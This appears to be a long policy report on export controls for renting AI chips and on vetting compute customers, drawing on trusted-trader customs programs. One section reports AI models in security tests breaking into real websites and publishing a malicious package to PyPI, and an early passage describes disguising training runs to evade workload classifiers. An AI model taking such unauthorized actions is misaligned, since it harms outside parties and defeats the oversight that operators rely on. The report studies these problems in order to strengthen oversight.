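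More checks help much less if the inspector doesn't recognize what is there. Suppose an officer who opens a container of contraband notices it only 43 percent of the time, the lowest detection rate for disguised training. Over 20 shipments, the chance of catching the smuggler then falls from 46 percent to 23 percent. Even 23 percent is optimistic, because it assumes an officer who misses the contraband once might notice it next time, while a classifier fooled by a disguise will often be fooled by it again.

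Kimpson and colleagues tested something like this with their simulated building meter, applying the most effective disguise they had found to 200 training runs and monitoring each for 24 hours. The test flagged 44 percent of the runs within an hour and 87 percent by the end of the day. For 25 of the runs, the evidence did not build up, so the test would not have flagged them however long it continued. With the disguise, a small model needed 93 percent more computing to learn as much, but for a customer who could afford that, monitoring beyond 24 hours would have added little risk of detection.

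A workload's purpose can also go undetected. Even if a provider's classifier correctly labeled all 17,280 windows in a day, the provider might not learn whether the model being trained predicts rain or writes malicious software.

### When the customer is honest

A job can also depart from its description by accident. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into another machine on a network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic, the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests, and the models treated the real systems they found there as part of the exercise.

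In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the model failed to reach the fictional target, found the real site online and compromised it. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers download Python software. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

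Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six of them, according to figures quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). The earliest happened in April, about three months before the report. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In September it judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

Vetting would not have prevented any of this, because Anthropic was a real company running the security tests it meant to run. The purpose, scale and method of the tests didn't change. A perfect classifier would have correctly identified the workload as running a finished model. The false part of the description was the claim that the machines had no internet access.

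That is one of the easier things for a provider to check. Providers already measure the traffic that enters and leaves their clusters, so connections to the open internet from machines that should have none would stand out without anyone reading their contents. Blocking those connections would be better still, because the model could not then have reached the real website. Anthropic says that when it went back over its records for the September assessment, the first scan looked for similar evidence, such as public internet addresses in the transcripts.

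Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. A block would not have helped because the connection itself was allowed, so someone would have had to look at what the model was doing with it.

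## US export law: shipment rules applied to remote access

Compute providers could run many of the checks described so far, but few laws require them to. In the United States, export control is the obvious candidate for such a requirement, because the government already uses it to decide who may have advanced chips. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, apply to particular events. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. If an event needs a license, someone must get it beforehand. Renting out chips already installed in a data center involves no obvious export, reexport, or transfer.

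### Why renting was not exporting

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how its regulations apply. It concluded that the regulations do not cover a company that provides computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley Rein. BIS also took the view that a company did not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they could not download it and did not receive its code, a license key or controlled technology.

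In the 2020s, a Chinese company that could not buy chips could generally rent them abroad without a license. This makes sense if exporting means that an object leaves the country. When a customer in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia and the customer gets the results of a calculation. But by then those results could be worth as much as the chip.

### Two partial fixes in 2026

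The first 2026 change, which BIS published in the Federal Register in January, concerned sales to China itself. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse a license, but it now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. Among other conditions, the Chinese recipient must run know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access, and the applicant must list remote end users with ties to certain named countries.

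BIS had thus attached conditions about a service to a license for goods. The weakness is that the list of remote users describes only the recipient's plans at the time the supplier applies. If the recipient takes on another user six months later, its own checks should still apply, but the chips will already be in China. American officials will then have few ways of learning who logs in, and their main leverage will be their control over the next license.

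The second change came on 31 May, in the guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) traces the underlying license requirement to November 2023. The requirement applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the government's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It also applies to their subsidiaries anywhere. The guidance confirmed that it had outlasted the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion.

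A seller therefore had to ask who was getting the chips as well as where they were going, but only at delivery. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that data centers did not have to stop servicing servers they already had. A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia could avoid the requirement by renting chips bought by a data center under other ownership, which is roughly how Apex's agreements with Megaspeed work.

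### What the November rule requires

The November 2026 rule targets that arrangement. The text from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a supplier to have a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to or for what this report calls restricted customers. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there. A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban such rentals outright.

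The restrictions apply to data centers "wherever located" and depend on where the customer is headquartered, so the data center's location matters much less than it usually does under an export rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported instead that they apply to data centers in embargoed countries.

Data centers in the United States are probably one large exception to the new control. If an American company buys chips and installs them in Virginia, there is no export because nothing leaves the country, and no reexport or in-country transfer because both take place abroad. The preamble also refers repeatedly to "overseas" data centers. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 chips in Virginia therefore seems to fall outside the control, even though the US government has far more power over a data center there than over one in Thailand.

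The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. Suppose a new company with no other announced customers orders 5,000 chips and has just signed a contract with a Chinese AI developer. A seller who decides not to ask what the chips are for has knowledge under this definition, but one who asks, gets a plausible answer and finds nothing to contradict it probably does not, even if the answer was a lie.

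Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without the rule on linked data centers, an operator could divide 3,000 chips among four buildings on one campus and stay below the threshold in each. But the rule depends on links between data centers, so a restricted customer could rent 700 chips (about 11.1 million TPP) from each of four unrelated operators and have 2,800 chips without any operator passing the threshold. If the customer connects the four sites itself, an official might argue that it has linked them, but each operator might know nothing about the other three.

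It is also unclear how to add up the computing power at one site. Suppose three unrelated restricted customers each rent 300 chips from the same data center. Each customer's chips total about 4.8 million TPP, and all three customers' chips total 14.3 million. The preamble refers in one place to "an entity" and in others to "companies", so the operator may or may not need to combine the three customers' totals. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and how computing power is aggregated toward it are key issues for companies to comment on.

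Shared machines are similarly hard to count against the threshold. If a restricted customer may use 1,500 chips for twelve hours each night, it has access to about 23.8 million TPP during those hours, which is nearly twice the threshold, but an average of 11.9 million over the whole day, which is just below it. Since TPP measures capacity, the first figure is the more natural reading, but a cloud provider that shifts customers among machines every few minutes would want to know for certain which one applies.

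The word "indirect" is also unclear. The preamble covers direct or indirect access to computing power, and mentions running models as well as training them. A software company in Singapore might rent 2,000 chips to run a chatbot and sell subscriptions to offices in Shenzhen. Those offices would receive the chatbot's answers without controlling any chips. If that counts as indirect access, then nearly any online service with Chinese business customers provides it too.

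### Recommender systems

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. That judgment is reasonable as far as the software is concerned, and without the exemption a Chinese retailer might need a license to recommend products to customers in Jakarta.

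But the exemption depends on the purpose of the computing, which is the hardest thing for a provider to check. Many companies that run large recommender systems, including Alibaba, also build language models. Suppose such a company rents 2,000 chips to train recommenders and in its fifth month moves 800 of them to a language model. The 800 chips come to about 12.7 million TPP, so the data center would now need a license. As with the forecasting company, the operator could not detect the switch from the bill or with a training classifier, so it would have to rely on the customer's word or look at the workload itself.

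### Chips delivered in January, a customer signed in June

Suppose an American server maker sells 2,000 H100s to a Norwegian data center operator in January 2027. The November rule separately requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion, but Norway is not on that list. When the server maker asks who will use the machines, the operator names two banks and a university, all of them real. The operator has no plans to serve restricted customers. The server maker needs no license under the remote-access control.

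In June one of the banks leaves, and the operator rents 1,000 of the chips to a company registered in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. Those chips total about 15.8 million TPP, so this rental is over the threshold.

No chip has moved since January, and under the 2009 opinion the rental is not an export. The rule still covers the rental by treating the change as a new transfer of the chips. An in-country transfer is a change in end use or end user, which can happen without moving the machines. Morrison Foerster notes that the control applies even if the current holder of the chips was not a party to the original sale. It also has no *de minimis* exception, the usual allowance for foreign-made products containing little controlled American content. A Norwegian operator with Taiwanese servers still needs an American license if the chips inside are on the list.

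The operator has to notice, since it knows that it has a new customer and can ask who owns the company. The server maker may not hear about the contract, and its own duty depends on what it knew in January. If it had known then that the operator was negotiating with the Singaporean company, it would probably have needed a license for the original sale.

The preamble is less definite about who must apply. It puts the duty on the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". This causes no trouble if one company owns and runs everything, but a finance company might own the chips, a property company the building and a third company the cloud service, with a reseller signing the contract. Any of the four could plausibly think one of the others should apply. The reseller may be the only one that knows the customer's name.

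Suppose the operator makes an honest mistake. The Singaporean company hides its parent behind a local shareholder, the operator checks the register and finds nothing wrong, and in August a newspaper identifies the real owner. The operator did not have this knowledge in June, when the transfer took place. It has it in August, but by then it is only continuing a service it has already begun. A cautious lawyer would tell it to suspend the account and apply for a license. It is harder to say which event in August needs the license, because the end user is the same company and only the operator's information has changed.

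A provider renting out compute can learn the decisive fact at any point during the service, while it can still cut off access. An exporter of goods seldom has this problem, because after delivery it has nothing left to stop.

### The 90-day period

Services that began before the rule are even harder to fit into a law about transfers. For example, a data center in Thailand might have rented 2,000 chips to the same restricted customer since 2025. If no new chips arrive and nothing about the customer changes, BIS has no new export, reexport or transfer to license.

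The rule covers these cases with a 90-day deadline for existing services, which falls on 17 February 2027. A normal export rule would make an unlicensed transaction a violation. Here the department instead threatens "future export restrictions", which suggests that the data center would lose access to later deliveries but leaves open whether continuing the service is itself illegal. The department may have chosen this threat because the delivery of the chips, the only transaction it could clearly license, took place before the rule existed.

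As the preamble is worded, the operator must also obtain the license within the 90 days, not just apply for it. An operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline if BIS was slow. Comments on the rule close on 19 January, which leaves the department 29 days to change the provision before the 90 days run out. Goods already in transit when the rule took effect get a separate 30-day grace period if they meet certain conditions. Such grace periods are common in export rules and are easy to apply to goods because shipments eventually arrive.

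### A duty that can return

The November rule imposes a one-time duty on the server maker at each delivery. If the Norwegian operator orders another 500 chips in September, the server maker has to ask again, and this time, given a truthful answer, the server maker would need a license. It has no general duty to monitor the data center between deliveries, although another part of the export regulations forbids anyone to service an item they know was involved in a violation.

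The operator's duty, by contrast, can return whenever certain facts change. The table continues the Norwegian example, and each row is a separate case in which the operator has no license yet.

| Event | Who could notice | License needed under the remote-access control? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator signs a restricted customer for 500 chips | The operator | No, unless other restricted use counts toward the total |
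| That customer expands to 800 chips | The operator, from its own bills | Yes |
| A Chinese company buys a Swiss customer that already rents 1,000 chips | The operator, if it follows its customers' ownership | Probably |
| A restricted customer with 1,000 chips switches from recommenders to language models | The operator, if it can tell them apart | Yes |
| A thief in China uses a Norwegian bank's key to run 1,000 chips | The operator or the bank | Unclear: the operator has not knowingly provided anything |

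In the Swiss case, everything inside the data center stays the same, and the same engineer is at the keyboard. An operator that checked ownership only when the customer signed would miss the later change in ownership, even if the original check was flawless.

The legal duty is intermittent, but an operator can meet it reliably only by watching its customers almost continuously. The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. The preamble does not specify how often they must do this, and its description of the control does not mention metering, login checks or records of workloads. An operator could reasonably conclude that a yearly ownership check is enough, or that it needs an alert whenever a customer's parent company changes.

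The knowledge standard also gives operators a reason not to monitor closely. An operator with detailed monitoring will discover more changes, and each discovery may create a duty to apply for a license or turn a customer away. An operator that monitors little will discover less, and its failure to buy an expensive monitoring system may not count as deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS could reduce this problem by specifying which checks count as robust, so that operators would be safe if they ran those checks but not if they skipped them.

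The rule's one recurring duty is a monthly report required for an exemption. Companies headquartered in the United States that file these reports can receive chips in Malaysia and the other four higher-risk countries without the new destination license, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Most trusted traders have to file fewer reports. But eligibility depends on where the company is headquartered, and the exemption removes only the destination license. An American company that planned to rent the same chips to a restricted customer would still have to consider the remote-access control.

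### The department's reasons

The department calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". A restricted customer already needs a license to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, and the department sees little point in that requirement if the customer can rent the same chips instead. It says that access to so much computing can help a company train and run models for military and intelligence uses, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

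A model trained on rented chips is as useful to the customer as one trained on chips the customer owns. This similarity is a weaker argument for regulating sales and rentals equally, because Heim and Egan showed that a seller loses control of a chip while a provider keeps it. A government could therefore allow supervised rentals that it would not allow as sales. Under case-by-case review, BIS could make a license conditional on metering or regular reports about end users. It would then be using a shipment license to require continuous verification, although negotiating separately for each data center would take much of its limited staff time.

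### Objections from lawyers and others

The public objections so far come mainly from law firms, whose clients include the companies that would have to comply. Their most serious complaint concerns the department's contestable claims about the legal status of earlier deployments. Wiley Rein states that US export controls did not bar data centers from providing this kind of remote access before the new rule. (There were exceptions, such as for weapons work.)

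The department might answer by pointing to a sentence in the preamble that describes the existing requirement as covering exports "for" entities headquartered in the listed countries, rather than "to" them. If a data center in Indonesia ordered 2,000 chips because a Chinese company had agreed to rent all of them, an official could say that the chips were for the Chinese company from the start. This argument has some force when a single customer pays for the whole project in advance. It is hard to extend to an ordinary cloud provider that bought chips for general use and later rented some to a restricted customer, and such a provider would have concluded from the 2009 opinion that it was doing nothing wrong. For most rentals, the lawyers seem to have the stronger argument.

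Wiley Rein's view of the opinion itself is more moderate. The firm thinks the rule materially narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. A provider that rents chips to a German carmaker, or 200 chips to a Chinese one, can apparently still rely on the principle that supplying computing capacity is not an export.

Other objections are about procedure. The Commerce Department put the 132-page rule into force without taking comments first. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve this kind of rule for emergencies, and that Commerce relied on the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual steps. The department can argue that advance notice would have given restricted customers months to sign long contracts, but it had known about the gap for years, which makes the hurry harder to explain.

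The rule's authorship is also odd, since BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This does not make the rule wrong, but BIS staff will have to answer questions about how a text they did not draft applies to linked data centers and indirect access.

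Technology companies have said less in public, though they may be saving their arguments for the comment period. They have helped change policy before. Protests from industry and allied governments preceded the 2025 decision not to enforce the diffusion framework. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. That would make compliance easier to demonstrate, but operators would need more chips for the same work because they couldn't share idle chips between the two pools.

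No amendment or lawsuit appears to have followed in the rule's first weeks. A challenger would have a difficult case, because the 2018 act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary procedure for suing a federal agency. The challenger would probably have to argue that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it, with the department's 2009 opinion as the best evidence. The department would reply that it is still licensing chips and is only taking their purpose into account.

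### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle that argument by giving the department power over remote access itself. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill from Representative Mike Lawler of New York, would amend the 2018 act to let BIS control remote access to an item as it controls the item's export, reexport or in-country transfer. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. It does not appear to have become law, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it is still not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

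The bill would simplify several of the cases above. BIS could require the Norwegian operator to get a license to sell access, regardless of when the chips arrived or who owns them. In the Thai case, it could license the continuing service directly, without having to threaten future deliveries. It could also require a license for access to the Virginia data center, which the present rule doesn't cover because there is no transfer. A statute would be harder to undo than a rule. The November rule abolished its predecessor less than two years after the earlier rule was published, and a later administration could abolish the November rule too.

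The argument against the bill is that it would give one agency authority over a very large industry. Millions of foreigners use American cloud services every day, and "remote access to a controlled item" could cover much ordinary business unless BIS drew the limits carefully. Foreign customers might also move to providers that use no American technology, as Heim and Egan feared they would under a broad ban. The November rule's threshold and exemption for recommenders show that the department can write narrower limits, but the bill would leave it mostly to the department whether to do so.

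The bill also would not by itself require anyone to check a customer more than once. It would add a fourth event that can require a license, alongside export, reexport and transfer, but BIS could cover that event with a single approval at the start of a contract. To detect a change of ownership in the fifth month or a new kind of workload in the tenth, BIS would have to write those checks into the license and find someone to review the results.

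## Which parts of trusted-trader design carry over

The November rule requires data center operators to check their customers but leaves most of the method to the operators. Trusted-trader programs have developed tools for such checks, from ownership forms to container seals, and some may suit rented computing even if the programs as a whole don't. The US government included many of the same tools in its earlier Data Center Validated End User (VEU) program, so that program's rules help show which ones fit.

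### The 2024 program for data centers

Validated end user (VEU) status dates from 2007, according to BIS (2025), and lets approved companies in China and India receive listed goods without a license for each shipment. In October 2024, the Federal Register rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the program to data centers elsewhere, except in countries under a US arms embargo. BIS expected the rule to produce ten applications.

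The application resembled a CTPAT security profile but required more information about customers. An operator had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented that, and disclose any business with organizations on US blacklists. It described its guards, network, rules for staff access, and plans for logging activity and handling incidents. It also had to explain how much computing each planned end use would need. A cloud provider had to describe how its tenants, the customers who rent from it, would log in. The operator's national government had to give assurances about safe use.

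A committee from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, judged each application. If the committee approved, BIS would send the operator a letter with conditions suited to the risk. The rule's examples included barring anyone who worked for a company on the Entity List, and not supplying computing above certain thresholds to organizations of concern. BIS could therefore use these letters to restrict remote access two years before the November rule made that restriction a general control.

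An approved operator had to report twice a year on its chips, how it was using them, its current customers and what each customer was doing. Officials could review its records on site, and BIS could revise, suspend or revoke its status. The rule also treated the application as a set of "continuing representations", so the operator had to report any material change promptly.

It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data center on these terms. The program shows how a government adapted trusted-trader tools to computing, but not how well they worked.

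### The 2025 version and what is left of it

BIS rewrote the program in January 2025 as part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The new guidelines, in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, divided the status into universal and national. Companies from the United States and a list of close allies could get universal status, which covered data centers in many countries. Companies from most other countries could get national status if their government had an arrangement with the U.S. government. A company with universal status could put no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country outside the allied list.

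The security requirements became much more detailed. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Every year an accredited outside assessor had to confirm that the operator met federal cybersecurity standards.

The guidelines also barred an operator from training the most advanced models for a customer from outside the allied countries without BIS's permission, though it could rent chips to that customer for running models. It could also fine-tune an advanced model (train a finished model further) using up to 25 percent of the operations that the original training took. For a model that took 10^26 operations, the limit would be 2.5 × 10^25, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. To stay within that limit, the operator would have had to meter the customer's work and distinguish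 fine-tuning from new training.

BIS never used these guidelines. The main security requirements were not due until 15 January 2026, according to JD Supra, and BIS had abandoned the framework by then. Morrison Foerster names two parts of the framework that survive the November 2026 rule: an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips. Neither concerns vetting data centers. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors (Gayed, 2026), reports in one place that the rule removed the whole Data Center VEU framework and in another that it removed the caps. The 2025 version is therefore almost certainly gone, but it is unclear whether the 2024 version has come back.

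### Approval for the operator, not its customers

Both versions vetted the companies that run data centers. A bank or start-up that rented from an approved operator did not become approved itself.

Operators are in some ways a better party to vet than their tenants. A data center stays at one address, and an inspector can examine its guards, locks and machines. The operator can also cut off a tenant, so a government that trusts the operator can ask it to step in when a tenant causes trouble. In CTPAT terms, the operator resembles the importer, and its tenants resemble the foreign factories that the importer promises to screen.

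But most of the strict requirements applied only on site. Under the 2025 guidelines, an operator had to check a technician's employment history before letting them near the servers unescorted. An engineer at a tenant company could control a thousand chips in the same building from another continent, and the operator had to rely on its own "end user due diligence" to find out who that engineer was.

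Semiannual reports were also slow for this purpose. Suppose a new tenant had signed on 1 July and rented 1,000 H100s. The operator's report for the second half of the year was due on 15 January, so officials might not have seen the tenant's name until 198 days after it signed. By then, at 40 percent of peak speed, the chips could have performed about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly twice what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. If the tenant had left in December, its name might never have appeared, because the rule required a list of current customers. The duty to report material changes might have closed this gap, but the rule didn't specify whether a new tenant counted as one.

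A government could give the operator a status like this and still need a separate way to judge its tenants. To judge them, it would have to apply the trusted-trader tools to the tenants themselves.

### What changes slowly enough to check in advance

Vetting a customer in advance makes sense if its ownership, security controls and record change slowly, as they do for many customers. A public university may have the same owner for a century, and a hospital that protects its passwords well this year will probably do so next year.

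A company's ownership usually stays the same for years and then changes in a day. In cargo, customs learns from ownership disclosures who will answer for a problem. In rented computing, ownership can also determine whether the customer may have the chips, because BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) and the November rule both consider where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

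Ownership disclosure carries over, but it should go further than the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to identify 25 percent owners. The 2025 VEU guidelines would be a better model because they required operators to report any stake in them, and any debt or similar obligation, held by a company from a restricted country. The only exception was for very small investments in companies listed on an allied country's stock exchange. A provider could ask its largest customers for the same information.

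Ownership rules can also change while a customer's owners stay the same. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would extend its controls to affiliates of certain blacklisted companies. It then suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (PolicyRisk, *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*). If the suspension ends then, a customer with a blacklisted owner could pass a check in December and fail it a month later.

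A security self-assessment makes the applicant look for its own weak points and gives an inspector specific statements to test. This works for compute customers too, but the questions are different. A provider would want to know who can issue keys, whether each person has a separate login, what happens when somebody leaves, and whom it can call outside business hours. It could check some of the answers against its own login records on the first day, whereas customs officers have to visit a site to check its physical security.

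A control can fail long before the documents that describe it are updated. METR had security certification when a bug silently turned off the login on one researcher's server. It could have passed an annual assessment just before the failure and another after the repair.

On-site validation would reveal less about a remote customer than it does about a factory or a data center. A visit to the customer's office can show that the company exists and employs people who might need a thousand chips. That would help detect front companies, and it would have raised questions about the near-empty offices described in Senator Cotton's letter on Megaspeed. But the visitors would not see what the chips were doing in another country. The provider could learn more from a drill in which, with the customer's agreement, it reports a fictitious key theft on a Saturday and times how long the customer takes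 to answer the phone and cancel the key.

The customer's record is probably the weakest of these, at least for AI companies. Many are too new to have much of a record, and two clean years are mainly evidence about the people who were in charge at the time.

### A start-up changes hands

Suppose a Danish start-up that designs industrial enzymes signs a two-year contract in January 2027 for 1,000 H100s at a Swedish data center. The provider vets the company carefully and finds that the founders own 60 percent, European funds own the rest, every engineer has a separate login, and the founders have a good record at an earlier company. The provider then makes the start-up a trusted customer.

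In September 2027, a company in Shenzhen lends the start-up €5 million, with the right to turn the loan into shares. The two companies sign a merger agreement in mid-November, and the Shenzhen company becomes the owner on 3 January 2028. That morning, the same engineers log in from the same office and continue the same job.

If the provider reviewed customers every three years, it would not check again before the contract ended. In a yearly review in December 2027, it would see the founders still in control and would miss signs of the coming sale unless the form covered loans and pending deals. The next yearly review would come a few weeks before the contract ended. Over the contract's second year, the chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the new parent could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 in about 96 days. At 15.8 million TPP, the rental is also large enough that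 the provider would probably need a license under the November rule from the day of the sale.

The original vetting contained no errors, and the start-up's ownership changed only once in two years, which is slow by most standards. But that change completely altered the customer's legal position. For facts like ownership, the average rate of change matters less than whether somebody tells the provider when a change happens.

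The provider could make that more likely through the contract:

- The start-up would have to report any loan or investment from a restricted country within a few days, so the provider would have heard from it in September.
- It would have to report a sale when the parties sign, not when the sale is complete. The 2025 VEU guidelines required 60 days' notice before a company with universal status moved chips between countries, and a provider could ask for the same before a change of owner.
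- Trusted status would lapse automatically on the day of the sale unless the provider had already renewed it.

The lapse matters most because it gives the start-up something to lose by staying silent. The founders could still lie, but they would have to hide the deal from company registers and the press, and the buyer would have to want it hidden. The provider should also check those sources itself. A sale through a secret nominee might escape all these checks, and the start-up would then in effect be a front company.

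An honest start-up should not necessarily lose all its access, since the buyer may only want its enzymes. If the data center had no other restricted customers, the provider could cut the start-up to 700 chips, below the threshold, while it applied for a license to restore the rest. If the start-up had bought the chips and run its own data center, BIS's May guidance might have let it keep using all of them "until further notice", according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). Heim and Egan's argument would instead suggest treating rented chips more leniently, because someone else can still switch them off.

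### Partners, seals and spot checks

Under CTPAT, importers screen their partners because customs cannot visit every factory. Compute providers have the same problem with resellers and with companies that sell software agents. A provider can pass on its duties by contract, requiring a reseller to check who owns its customers and to report their incidents. The provider should also require a separate sub-account for each customer so that it can see each one's use directly.

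A signed promise alone would be a poor substitute. The 2025 framework also included an exception that let buyers in allied countries receive chips after signing a certificate once (BIS, 2025). The buyer promised, among other things, not to rent the chips to companies from other countries for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The promise remained binding, but nobody had to show later that the buyer had kept it.

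Seals and chain-of-custody records carry over easily for the chips themselves, which are shipped like other goods. The VEU guidelines asked operators to use vetted shippers, tamper protection and an inventory on arrival. Seals have no direct counterpart for the work that runs on the chips, because a paying customer is entitled to change its software every day. Attestation and device-bound keys each provide part of the protection a seal gives, but neither covers a whole rental.

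Usage logs would serve the other function of custody records, showing who was responsible at a given moment. The 2025 guidelines required operators to keep these logs. Each entry should link a job to a sub-account and a named person.

Random inspection is less useful for remote compute than in customs, because occasional checks of a workload can easily miss a short attack. It works better for things that persist, such as ownership and logs. An auditor could pick 20 customers at random each quarter, reconstruct who owns them and compare their declared work with the provider's logs. This would also test whether the provider was doing its job, as BIS's on-site reviews of VEU records could have done.

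### Incident reports, suspension and appeal

In cargo, a report of a broken seal or a stolen truck helps customs protect later shipments. A compute provider needs reports for the same reason, but also to stop incidents still in progress. The VEU guidelines gave operators 30 days to report chips that had gone missing in transit. That would be far too long for a stolen key, because the whole theft at METR took three weeks. A customer should report a stolen key within hours, and the provider should not treat an early report as a reason to withdraw trusted status. Otherwise the customers with the most to lose will be tempted to wait until they are sure the key was stolen.

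Suspension also affects compute customers differently from importers. A company that loses CTPAT status can go on importing, with more inspections. Similarly, an operator that failed to get VEU status could still apply for ordinary licenses. But if a provider suspends a customer's access, the customer's work stops. Providers would do better to separate withdrawing trusted status from cutting off access. They could withdraw the status quickly and on fairly weak evidence, leaving the customer with ordinary limits, and keep a full cut-off for serious cases.

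How long the provider can wait before stopping a job depends on what it suspects. If it suspects undeclared training, it can usually hear the customer's explanation first, because 72 hours on 1,000 chips adds about 1.0 × 10^23 operations, or about 3% of DeepSeek-V3's total. If it suspects an intruder, it should stop the job and ask afterwards. In the same 72 hours, an intruder could run 720 attacks the size of the earlier one on a hospital, each using 100 chips for an hour. If the provider is wrong, the customer has lost 72,000 chip-hours, worth $360,000 at $5 each, and should get credit for them.

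BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's and SK hynix's chip plants in China from the VEU program's older branch, which covers factories. The decision was published on 2 September and took effect 120 days later, on 31 December. Both companies received annual licenses instead, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, and this suggests that BIS still considered them acceptable recipients. A long notice period is reasonable for factories that need to plan equipment deliveries, but a customer with 758 H100s could use the same 120 days to perform about 3.1 × 10^24 operations, nearly enough to train DeepSeek-V3.

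The section of the regulations that set up Data Center VEU status provided for suspension and revocation but not for an appeal. A compute program would need an appeal process, because a false alarm can stop legitimate work and the provider may have misread its own data. The reviewer should be outside both the sales team, which would like to keep the customer, and the security team, which made the decision. For a full cut-off, a ruling within three days seems about right. Customers that rely on the service for urgent work, such as hospitals reading scans, would need a ruling the same day.

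### What trusted customers should get

Customs inspects members' cargo less often to free scarce inspectors for other cargo. A provider's meter monitors every account automatically, so switching it off for trusted customers would free almost no staff. It would also remove the check most likely to detect a stolen key or a changed workload, since both affect customers who have already passed vetting.

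Operators had to meet strict requirements to join the VEU program. In return, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain, American exporters could ship to them under one general authorization instead of many individual licenses. Approval reduced the paperwork for each shipment but required operators to tell BIS more about their customers.

A compute provider could offer similar rewards. Providers are also short of staff time, especially among the people who review large requests. A trusted drug company might ask for 1,000 chips and get them the same afternoon, while a new customer would wait a week for a review. Faster access adds little security risk if the provider meters usage from the first minute.

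Higher limits are riskier because anyone who steals the key gets the limit too. If the provider issues low-limit keys and lets a named person raise the limit for each large job, the customer still saves a week of review but has to make a phone call each time.

Less paperwork is probably the safest benefit. Providers could accept a common ownership file, much as EU member states recognize one another's AEO decisions. The customer would update the file once, and all its providers would learn of a change such as the Danish start-up's sale at the same time. A common customer number in the file might also help providers notice a training run split among several companies, although the antitrust concerns about sharing customer lists would apply here too.

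Customers may not find these benefits attractive enough. CTPAT members put up with its demands because ordinary importers face real delays at the border. Most customers who rent chips face no comparable delay, and one who did could switch to a less careful provider. Faster approval becomes valuable only if the law requires every provider to put customers without the status through a slower review. For the VEU program, the license requirement for chips served that purpose. For rented computing, the November rule requires a slower review only for restricted customers above the threshold, whom a government would be least willing to trust in advance.

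The table gives a verdict on each element for customers who rent chips remotely.

| Element | Function in cargo | Verdict | What would serve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and ownership disclosure | Identifies who is responsible | Carries over | A full ownership file, with a duty to report changes |
| Security self-assessment | Exposes weak points before a visit | Carries over | Questions about keys and logins, which the provider compares with its records |
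| On-site validation | Compares the description with practice | Carries over with changes | An office visit to confirm that the company is real, and drills to test its response |
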